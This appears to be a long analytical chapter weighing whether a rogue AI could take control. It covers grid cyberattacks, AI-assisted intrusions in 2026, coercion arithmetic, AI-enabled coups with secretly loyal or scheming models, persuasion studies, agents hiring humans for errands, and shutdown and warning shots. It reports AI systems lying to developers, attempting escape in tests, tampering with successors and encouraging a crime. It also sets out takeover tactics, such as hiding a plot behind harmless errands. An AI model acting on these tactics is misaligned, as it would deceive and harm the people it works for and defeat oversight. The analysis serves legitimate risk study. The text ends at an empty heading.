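On 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian electricity companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to lecture notes from LMU Munich, this was the first publicly confirmed power cut caused by a cyberattack, and the outages lasted between one and six hours. The notes attribute the attack to Sandworm, a group of Russian state hackers. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) records that one of the companies lost 30 substations for three hours.

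Staff at the substations restored the power by hand because the companies could no longer rely on their control systems. The companies took much longer to recover fully than their customers did. Claims Journal (2016) reported that the affected sites were still running under constraints more than two months after the attack. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* suggests that the hackers probably wanted to test what they could do.

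The attack also took a long time to prepare. Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* says the hackers began studying the systems about six months in advance, while CyOTE (2025), an American programme on the security of industrial systems, traces the groundwork back to May 2014. On the longer estimate, the hackers worked for nineteen months to cut power for at most six hours.

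A second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a large substation near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the electricity the city was using that night. Staff again restored power by hand, this time in little more than an hour. Researchers who later studied the malware thought the hackers had tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage.

When Russia wanted longer blackouts in Ukraine, it used missiles and drones. In November 2022, President Zelensky said that a wave of strikes had left more than ten million Ukrainians without power, over forty times as many as the 2015 cyberattack had. A power-limited AI would have no missiles to use if its cyberattacks caused only short blackouts.

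Software can do physical damage. Outside estimates suggest that Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. For months, staff replaced broken machines without knowing why they kept failing. The United States and Israel reportedly spent years on the operation and tested the worm on copies of the centrifuges, though neither government has admitted it. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody had to carry the worm in. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

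### Stopping a grid and running one

Sceptics can draw several objections from this record. Control systems vary from site to site, so an attack prepared for one plant may be useless at the next. Operators can disconnect the computers and work by hand. Causing a blackout also doesn't give an attacker the ability to run the grid, which requires matching supply to demand every second, buying fuel, and sending crews to mend lines after a storm. The hackers in Ukraine could switch substations off, but to run the grid they would have needed the cooperation of its workers, who were busy restoring power.

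An AI in a datacentre also needs the grid. Large datacentres have diesel generators, often with enough fuel for a day or two, but after that someone has to deliver more. An AI could try to spare the regions where its copies run, but power stations and fuel suppliers in those regions depend on the rest of the country.

The objection about control is the strongest of these. The objection about variety has weakened because many plants now buy the same devices and software. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of how AI changes the risks to infrastructure, that AI tools add to this uniformity. If many operators use the same model or cloud service, one compromise could affect otherwise unconnected organisations.

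Manual operation requires enough people who know how to do it. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites an industry survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The Ukrainian companies worked under constraints for more than two months. A modern utility might therefore get through a short attack by hand but fail in a long one, especially if the attacker struck many utilities at once and they couldn't lend each other staff.

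### What AI had done by late 2026

In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The intruder left much of the technical work to Anthropic's Claude and used OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an analysis of more than 350 files from the break-in, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

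The intruder showed no real knowledge of industrial systems and had not set out to attack any. But within hours Claude had found a server that might lead to the utility's control systems and identified it as an important target. Claude tried to get in and failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever reached the control systems. Dragos has not yet observed AI attacking infrastructure autonomously, and says that current models offer attackers no new ways to damage industrial equipment. The models do save attackers time and supply expertise they lack.

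Attacks that summer had physical effects. In late July, hackers targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). At least 12 states reported attacks on water systems, and officials suspected a link to Iran (CBS News, *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). Some utilities took their systems offline, switched to manual operation and told residents to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*).

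Around the same time, hackers also reportedly forced a British power plant to close for four days. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that the closure did not affect Britain's wider electricity supply and that the disruption to American water was limited.

On 19 August, five American agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against a widely used family of Siemens industrial controllers. The agencies did not identify the hackers. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, quotes the agencies as calling this "an active threat", though they thought the hackers were probably still scouting and preparing for later attacks. The warning concerns people using AI as a tool, not an AI with aims of its own.

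*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed without a person's help. One of the two tests was a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the researchers multiplied the computing power available to a model, and they saw no sign of it levelling off.

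The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos later completed an industrial simulation in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The previous version had got stuck in the simulated office network before reaching the industrial part. These tests are easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the simulated networks and setting off an alarm had no consequences, as The Decoder explained when it reported the earlier failure.

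The security company Frenos tested how well ten models could plan attacks, without carrying them out, as Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Three models produced a successful plan in about 90 per cent of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in only 18 to 32 per cent. Among models that anyone can download, the best non-American one succeeded in 36 per cent and the best American one in 5 per cent. These figures should be treated with some caution, because Frenos did not name the models and sells protection against such attacks. The models also received the kind of information about their targets that the hackers in Ukraine had spent months collecting. However, Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and better tools might have raised the scores.

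All this weakens the argument that attacks need long preparation, because an attacker could prepare for many plants at once if AI can learn how an unfamiliar plant works in hours. It weakens the argument about keeping control much less, since the water utilities that switched to manual operation regained control of their systems.

### Patches, outages and attribution

AI also helps defenders find flaws, which they then have to repair before hackers can use them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and another in Java, which many large companies rely on. Organisations hurried to install the patches, and some systems stopped working as a result. Power station operators face a harder choice than website operators, because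 they can't easily shut down a station to test a patch.

In November 2026, a series of large failures within a week made many people suspect an attack:

| Date | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | The US aviation authority's network, which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction |
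| 16 November | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | An NSA network for classified information | Patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or the work of hackers. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own outages. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, argues that the absence of an attacker makes the outages frightening. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report that a cyberattack on an unclassified CIA system became public later in the month.

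A bad update and an attack can look the same from the outside for hours or days. Staff at Natanz mistook sabotage for faulty machines, and in November many people blamed hackers for what seem to have been faults. A rogue AI could take advantage of this by attacking while everyone was installing patches. Officials could also mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate against a rival country.

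Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, saw a related problem when senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France role-played a crisis in which criminals used an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding.

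### Attacks without superintelligence

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that the danger doesn't depend on a superintelligence. They define a military AI cyber agent as a weapon that plans and carries out cyberattacks without human direction. They accept that a rogue drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but say software can copy itself and keep attacking without either.

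They expect governments to build such agents because threatening a rival's electricity, fuel and water seems a cheap way to deter or coerce it. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Rivals would then rush to deploy their own agents before testing them properly. If one escaped, it could spread copies or parts of itself across computers in many countries, and defenders might never be certain they had found them all.

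In 2025, Dubber and Lazar judged that AI tools could already handle every stage of a cyberattack except the last, deciding what to do with the access gained. They knew of no government that had deployed a fully autonomous agent. The Monterrey case fits this account quite well, since a person set the task but Claude recognised by itself that the control systems were important.

One objection is that such an agent would be too fragile to cope with messy real networks. Dubber and Lazar reply that two computer worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion in damage although neither could adapt. This is good evidence that a disruptive program doesn't have to be clever, but weaker evidence about essential services, because the worms mostly damaged ordinary office computers. Dubber and Lazar also concede that a model spread across many distant machines would be slow and might be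 easier to detect.

An escaped agent would also depend on supplies more than the paper suggests. It needs computers with electricity, and each blackout it caused would shut down any copies running in the affected area once the backup power ran out. It could still cause a catastrophe before then, but the paper describes an agent that wrecks infrastructure and doesn't explain how such an agent would come to govern anybody.

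RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents provides some support for the warning about preparedness. Many participants told Smith and colleagues that current capabilities would be insufficient against the attack in the scenario, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was behind it. But the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread very widely, so the exercise provides little evidence about how likely such a spread is.

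### What coercion would need

Disruption could give an AI control if people obeyed it to avoid further disruption. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that coercion depends on damage that has not happened yet, because giving in cannot prevent harm already suffered. An AI would therefore need to hold back some of its ability to do harm, and the victim would have to believe that it had done so.

A simple model shows what else matters. Let *D* be the damage from one day without a service, and *T* the number of days for which the attacker can keep the service down, counting repeated attacks. Let *p* be the chance that the attacker carries out its threat if the victim refuses, and *q* the chance that it does so even if the victim obeys. Obeying makes sense for the victim only if the demand costs less than the harm it avoids:

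cost of the demand < (*p* − *q*) × *D* × *T*

Suppose a blackout costs a country $5 billion a day, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.3. Obeying is then worth up to $5 billion to the government if operators can disconnect the attacker and restore power in two days, and up to $150 billion if they need sixty. To avoid losses of that size, a government might pay the AI or promise to leave a datacentre running, but it would lose far more by handing over its armed forces. The model ignores panic and deaths, which could make leaders give in sooner. It also ignores that giving in would probably encourage further demands.

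To coerce anyone with cyberattacks, an AI would have to make its threat credible. After a week like the one in November, anyone could claim to have caused the outages and threaten more. To prove its claim, an AI would have to do something like announce a blackout in advance, and defenders would then know where to look. Dubber and Lazar mention, in discussing arms control, that a secret flaw loses its value once it is disclosed. Cyberattacks are therefore awkward for coercion, because each demonstration may weaken the threat. Ben Buchanan's *The Hacker and the State* (2020), which they cite on coercion, argues that hacking is generally much better for changing a situation quietly than for making threats.

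The AI's promises would also have to be credible. If victims expected an attack whatever they did, *p* and *q* would be equal and they would have no reason to obey. Criminal gangs that lock companies' files can build a reputation for unlocking them after payment, but a rogue AI making its first demand would have no such record.

Repeated access is just as important. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid caused one short blackout in each attack, and the companies recovered without having to make any concessions. The advances of 2026 matter most here, because an AI that knew of many separate flaws, or could find new ones faster than people could patch them, would be much harder to get rid of.

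Finally, the victim must be unable to disconnect. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand can ignore the threat, though it may have to pay some overtime. A hospital group or bank that can't function without its network is in a weaker position. In May 2021, criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel for the American East Coast. They never controlled the pipeline itself, but the company shut it down as a precaution and paid them about $4.4 million, which it could easily afford.

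Coercion therefore looks more useful to an AI for gaining money or time than for taking control. Many small concessions could still add up, particularly if companies kept them secret. But an open threat against a country would reveal to every government that a hostile AI existed, and governments might respond by shutting down networks themselves.

### Hardening infrastructure against a superintelligence

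After RAND's extinction study, Vermeer worked with Chad Heitzenrater on how to keep an AI from gaining control of physical systems. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, they hypothesise that reliable protection is feasible even against a superintelligence, because intelligence can't overcome the limits of mathematics and physics.

In their example, an AI called AIvan tries to read a secret message from Alice to Bob. They assume AIvan is more and more capable, up to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by keeping their keys offline, shielding their equipment against stray radio signals, and finally using a one-time pad. This is a random key as long as the message, which they use once and destroy. Suppose AIvan intercepts the letters QZK. One possible key turns them into YES and another turns them into OFF, and every key is equally likely. However intelligent AIvan is, it learns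 only the length of the message.

One-time pads are mathematically secure, but only if people follow the rules for using them. In the 1940s, Soviet officials reused some of their pads, and American codebreakers read parts of about 3,000 messages. A power grid is also much harder to protect than a secret message, because it has to let thousands of workers, suppliers and devices exchange information every day.

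Vermeer and Heitzenrater recognise that an AI might get around the mathematics by persuading a person to help. They answer that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the AI, and that operators can require several people to act together. This helps most if the same AI can't make the same argument to all of them. They aim to make each attack take more time and resources, which gives people longer to notice it, but they don't promise perfect protection.

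Critics reply that some of these safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Stuxnet reached a plant with no internet connection. A shielded room doesn't help if somebody inside it does what the AI wants. Reviewing and rebuilding a country's infrastructure could take years, which might be too long if AI improves quickly, and a superintelligence might invent an attack that nobody had prepared for. The same critics still consider the idea worth pursuing, because a well-protected water system resists attack from a rogue AI, a criminal or a hostile government, whereas aligning one company's AI does nothing about another company's.

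Vermeer and Heitzenrater call their view a hypothesis, and nobody can test it against a superintelligence. The case for hardening is much stronger against the AI systems of 2026, which mostly exploit familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and controllers anyone can reach over the internet. Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping manual controls and paper records, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the next. Thapa and colleagues suggest limiting what any AI inside a plant may do, requiring human approval for important actions, and making sure staff can reverse its mistakes.

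Offline copies of data can make it much easier to recover from a cyberattack. When the NotPetya worm wiped out the computers of the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it destroyed every copy of the data that staff needed to rebuild the network except one in Ghana, where a local power cut had taken the server offline before the worm arrived. Maersk rebuilt most of its network within about ten days.

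Most of this advice is old, and utilities have been slow to follow it because many are short of staff and money. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make American water utilities take basic precautions, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. The officials in the European exercises found that their national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. By October 2026, the White House, AI companies and security organisations had started programmes to help utilities pay for better protection.

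## Persuasion, coups and the need for human cooperation

In March 1920, about 5,000 troops opposed to Germany's elected government marched into Berlin and declared a civil servant named Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army declined to fight them, and the government fled. But workers across the country went on strike, many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

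Kapp held the capital, but he couldn't run the state because the people whose work it depended on refused to work for him. A rogue AI could meet the same refusal. This is the strongest form of the organisational objection, because it applies even to an attacker who already has soldiers.

### Why a few soldiers are sometimes enough

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some took very few soldiers. About 150 overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

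Davidson explains how this is possible in a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *46*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to kill one another and want to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. The plotters seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim starts to come true. Some plotters call the commanders together, tell them everyone has already agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. A tenth of an army can win this way, even if most of the rest prefer the old government, because they don't know they are the majority.

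A coup thus needs active help from a few people and acquiescence from nearly everyone else. That acquiescence may not last. French troops restored Gabon's president within days, and Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed back power.

An AI might find it especially hard to get people to go along with a coup. Soldiers may accept a general who looks like the winner, but they have no tradition of accepting software as a leader, and foreign governments would have a strong reason to intervene. The AI would therefore probably have to hide its role and act through a person.

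The critic who doubted in 2022 that more AI researchers would greatly speed up science also doubted that this would work. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler won obedience through their presence, oratory and record, which an AI on a screen would struggle to match. A human front man could supply these, but the followers would be loyal to him, and the AI would depend on his goodwill. Money is a poor substitute for loyalty because governments can freeze it, and they could also blockade any territory the AI held. The critic also asked how an AI would learn to manage people, since humans need years of practice and many never become good at it.

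A reader replied that many people in history have ruled through someone else without holding a title, and that the official ruler only sometimes rebelled. The reader also expected AIs to learn social skills from reading the internet and talking to millions of people, a prediction that has held up well. The risk that a front man rebels is a harder problem, and it depends on whether he could manage without the AI. A leader with human guards and clerks can get rid of an AI adviser, but he can't if all his guards and clerks are copies of the AI.

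### Replacing the people who can refuse

Forethought's report is mainly about presidents, generals and company executives who use AI to seize power for themselves. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It describes three ways such AI could make a coup easier.

The AI might be openly loyal to whoever runs the institution. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. Software trained to follow the president's instructions would have dismissed the prosecutor. Forethought imagines an army that buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying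 which comes first. Davidson told AXRP that a president might need only 10 per cent of such systems to be loyal to him, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is awkward for designers, because doing nothing when the law is unclear sounds safe.

An AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. Suppose a chief executive has replaced his engineers with obedient AI systems. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, each generation does the same to its successor, and eventually one designs software for the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But Forethought describes the deception in today's models as basic and easy to discover, and inserting it takes so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. Davidson adds that somebody might keep a copy of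 the model and expose its loyalty five years later with a new test. He also argues that an army would use hundreds of different AI systems, and that contractors would check the designs.

Finally, a small group might have exclusive access to the best AI. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it, and it tells all the officers at the same moment that the coup has broad support and is already over. The adviser serves the same purpose as the captured radio station, but an officer who doubted a radio broadcast might use the adviser to check it.

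### When the AI acts for itself

If software already does the work of soldiers and clerks, nobody in those jobs is left to refuse, so it makes little difference to the public whether the software obeys a president or pursues its own aims. This part of the argument applies fully to a misaligned AI, but the account of how software gets those jobs does not. A president can publicly demand loyal robots, citing his position as commander-in-chief, but an AI has no office and would get the jobs only if the people handing them out believed it was loyal to them.

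Secret loyalty closely resembles scheming, in which an AI hides its own aims from its developers. Scheming is harder because the AI must work out for itself how to pass tests it has never seen, whereas a company that installs a secret loyalty can train the model to pass the tests auditors will use. Davidson therefore expects secret loyalties to become possible first. An AI that tampered with its successors' training, as Karnofsky expects, might have many copies of itself to help, but would also have to hide the work from the company.

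Exclusive access carries over least well to a rogue AI, because the AI can't stop its developer from giving auditors another model, whereas an executive can forbid others to use the best one. The hacked-adviser scenario needs hardly any change, because an AI that is already the adviser doesn't have to hack anything.

A human coup could also lead to an AI one. Davidson describes a president who stages a coup with the army's AI, believing that it is loyal to him when it is secretly misaligned. The AI later replaces him. The president would supply the legal authority and the public face, and he couldn't dismiss the AI because it would be his army. This answers the critic's point about front men, but only if the president trusts the AI completely. Davidson agrees that an executive who worried about misalignment would have a good reason not to attempt a coup.

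### What the persuasion experiments measured

Where people still do these jobs, an AI has to persuade or deceive them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The model tried to convince them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved average agreement by almost 12 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. In a follow-up on GPT-4o a month later, roughly 40 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

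The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Models prompted to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models prompted only to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the individual participant added less than half a point on average, which is little evidence that an AI could find and exploit each person's secret weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would gain only another 1.6 points. Training models specifically to persuade could help more, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

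Newer models are more persuasive than professional persuaders and competitive debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its advantage therefore came from the number of claims it could make, which would help less in persuading a guard who only has to decide whether to open a gate.

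The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. An AI that needed someone's support for longer would have to keep talking to them, though it could do that with very many people at once.

Getting people to act turned out to require different methods from changing their opinions. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a conversation with an AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying facts about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already supported the cause, which suggests that an AI looking for helpers should seek out people who already agree with it.

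The gap between AI and professionals was similar in fundraising. The 2026 study with the debaters also compared an AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

### From a petition to a mutiny

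Unlike signing a petition, which is legal and takes a minute, helping to seize a ministry could mean life in prison. Nobody can ethically test how many officers an AI could persuade to do so, but researchers do study AI persuasion of overseers as a risk in its own right.

The closest experiments are old and used human persuaders. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks. About two thirds went up to the maximum when the experimenter was in the room, but only about a fifth did when he gave instructions by telephone. This supports the critic's point about physical presence. But in a series of hoax calls, a caller who claimed to be a police officer persuaded managers at dozens of American restaurants and shops to detain and strip-search employees.

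The hoax relied on borrowed authority, which an AI can also use. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were AI-generated fakes. An AI would probably get further by forging an order from someone's superior than by arguing for a mutiny. The defence is simple, since the employee could have rung the finance chief on a known number.

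AI has encouraged at least one serious crime. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in 2021 that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot's replies included "That's very wise". Police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had gone. But Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan, so the case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen an existing intention but not that it can create one in a mentally healthy military officer.

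A plot also has to survive the people who say no. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time, and each has a chance *p* of agreeing, a chance *r* of reporting it, and otherwise ignores the message. If one report ends the plot, the chance of recruiting *k* people first is:

(*p* ÷ (*p* + *r*))^*k*

An AI recruiting accomplices gains far more from hiding the purpose of the work than from arguing well for it. If 2 per cent of the people it approaches agree to help and 20 per cent report it, the chance of recruiting ten before anyone reports it is about one in 26 billion. Tripling the share who agree, roughly what the AI achieved over the canvassers, improves this to about one in 2.3 million. If the recruiting AI instead offers harmless-looking errands, which 30 per cent accept and 0.3 per cent report, the chance rises to about 91 per cent.

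The model underestimates the AI's chances in some ways. Police ignore many reports, and an AI could run hundreds of separate plots under different names, so one report would end only one of them. It could also choose its targets carefully. But after several reports, investigators might recognise a pattern, and people might become more suspicious of every message.

### Errands for software

AI agents can already offer such errands. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets them hire people through a software connection. Krook quotes one advertisement for somebody to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

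Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined all 303 tasks publicly listed on the site on 20 February. About a third of them (99) came through software connections. The median pay was $25 per worker. Some tasks were plainly dubious, such as creating accounts in bulk, impersonating someone or helping to get past a login check. People can use the same connections, so a person may have been behind any of these tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar could not confirm that any AI had acted on its own.

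Workers couldn't tell either, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 employers as human, including every one that had used a software connection. But the site wasn't a very effective way to get things done. Only 37 tasks were marked as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the position. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page for a task and was never paid.

A worker sees only the task, not the plan it belongs to. Krook notes that somebody who unknowingly helps with a crime may lack criminal intent, and that an AI cannot have such intent in law, so it may be unclear whom to prosecute. Splitting up a plan works for deliveries, photographs and renting a room, but much less well for standing armed outside a ministry, where the purpose soon becomes obvious. Simple filters would also catch some of the worst requests. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven rules, which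 flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, with one false alarm.

### Holding one ministry for a month

Suppose a rogue AI wants to control a finance ministry for a month, so that it can keep paying salaries and pensions while cutting off money to its opponents. The figures below are invented to illustrate which jobs matter. Staffing one guard post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, so ten posts need 50.

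| People needed | Little automation | Office work automated | Most guards replaced too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who sign orders | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Payments and records staff | 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Computer and communications staff | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| Guards | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Maintenance, power and food | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 250 | 100 | 20 |

Not all of them would have to know what was happening. Payments staff might work normally if their orders came from the usual address and their salaries arrived. The officials who sign and the guards who keep out the lawful minister could hardly avoid knowing. These officials and guards number 60 in the first column, 55 in the second and 6 in the third.

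Suppose the AI picks its recruits so well that each is 95 per cent likely to join and 5 per cent likely to report it. The chance that all of them join is then about 5 per cent for 60 people, 6 per cent for 55 and 74 per cent for 6. Automating the office more than halves the total staff but barely helps the conspiracy, because most of the people it removes didn't need to know about the plot. Replacing the guards helps far more. Office automation also leaves far fewer people who could halt the ministry by striking, as Kapp's opponents did.

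The ministry would still depend on people outside the building. The central bank would have to carry out its payments, and the police and army would have to leave it alone. They would have plenty of time in a month to learn that the minister is missing. An AI could delay that discovery if the minister appeared to be giving the orders, either because the AI had forged them or because he was cooperating.

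Governments can keep some of the power to refuse even as they automate. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers and require more than one person to approve large operations. In the finance ministry, one company's AI could prepare payments and another's could check them, and a few officials could stop both. A rogue AI would then have to deceive or win over a rival system as well as the officials. But if both companies had built their products on the same model, the second AI's check might add very little.

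## Whether a rogue AI could be switched off

Probably the most common objection to takeover stories is that officials who discovered a rogue AI in their ministry could cut the electricity to the computers it runs on. This is a good objection, because the largest AI models run on thousands of specialised chips in huge buildings that need constant power and cooling. These buildings are easy to find on satellite photographs, and an electrician can disconnect them from the power supply.

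To switch off a rogue AI, somebody has to notice that it has gone rogue, somebody with authority has to decide to shut it down, and an electrician then has to be able to reach every machine that matters. The AI keeps running if people fail at any of these steps.

### How exposed datacentres are

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that datacentres are so easy to sabotage that no government could safely race to build a superintelligence. Rival governments would fear either the AI or the government that controlled it, and would disable the project before it was finished. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

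A rival could first spy on the project and secretly sabotage the training. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling systems or a nearby power station with malware, and as a last resort it could use missiles. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground datacentre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in.

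If a hostile government can stop a datacentre, its owner certainly can. But this argument assumes that the AI is in a known place and still under control. Hendrycks and colleagues are much less confident about stopping a powerful AI that has already got loose, when "there may be no wrestling back control". Sabotage is also a poor remedy for a rogue AI in another country, because bombing a foreign datacentre might start a war, especially if the other side didn't believe the AI was dangerous.

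A model's owner can stop it even if it runs in more than one place. As Vox points out, models like Claude and ChatGPT already run across several datacentres in ordinary use. Their developers know which ones, so using several makes a shutdown more complicated but not much harder.

### Whether there would be a warning

People would notice a rogue AI more easily if an earlier one had already attacked and failed. Researchers call a failed attack like this a warning shot. One critic of takeover scenarios thinks warning shots are very likely, because the first AI to attack will probably do so before it is ready.

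An AI that planned a takeover would have to estimate how long it needed to prepare. This estimate is very hard to make because it depends on engineering that the AI can't test in secret and on how billions of people will react. As Karnofsky pointed out, the AI also can't wait indefinitely. If many AIs are making such plans, the first to attack will be the one that has most underestimated the task.

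The critic illustrates this with a thousand AIs that all secretly plan to take over. Each needs ten years to prepare, and attacks once it has prepared for as long as it estimates it needs. These estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. On average, the first attack comes after about three and a half years, when the attacker has done only about a third of the preparation it needs. With only ten AIs, it comes after about seven years.

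This calculation assumes that the AIs make independent mistakes, which is doubtful, because a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake. If a shared error accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in their estimates, the first attack comes after eight years on average, and about one time in seven no AI attacks early. An AI that was 80 per cent prepared might also win. The critic accepts that rapid progress could undermine the argument too, since a newer and better AI might be ready before any of the older ones attacked. Warning shots are therefore more likely with many different AI systems that improve slowly than with many copies of a single system that improves fast.

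Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a gloomier answer in *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say a superintelligence wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second. They think any disaster that served as a warning would almost have to come from a much weaker AI, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might blame bad users and say they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

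Yudkowsky and Soares think people have already ignored several warnings. AI systems have lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They also cite Covid. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the possibility alone should have led governments to ban the riskiest research on making viruses deadlier. As of August 2025, such research was continuing with few restrictions worldwide.

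The critic expects people to react much more strongly once an AI has deliberately killed someone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and passengers were still taking off their shoes at airports two decades later. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same attacks to argue that a shock can produce a very strong reaction, but that people tend to act on plans they already have. The United States responded in part by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

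Both sides expect any early attack to come from a relatively weak AI, but they disagree mainly about how people would respond. Even a strong response might not make AI safe, because developers don't understand their models well enough to find out exactly what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause and redesign the spacecraft, whereas an AI developer usually retrains the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. But people don't need to understand an AI to switch it off, so the warning from an early attack could still help them stop the next one.

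### What officials decided in two exercises

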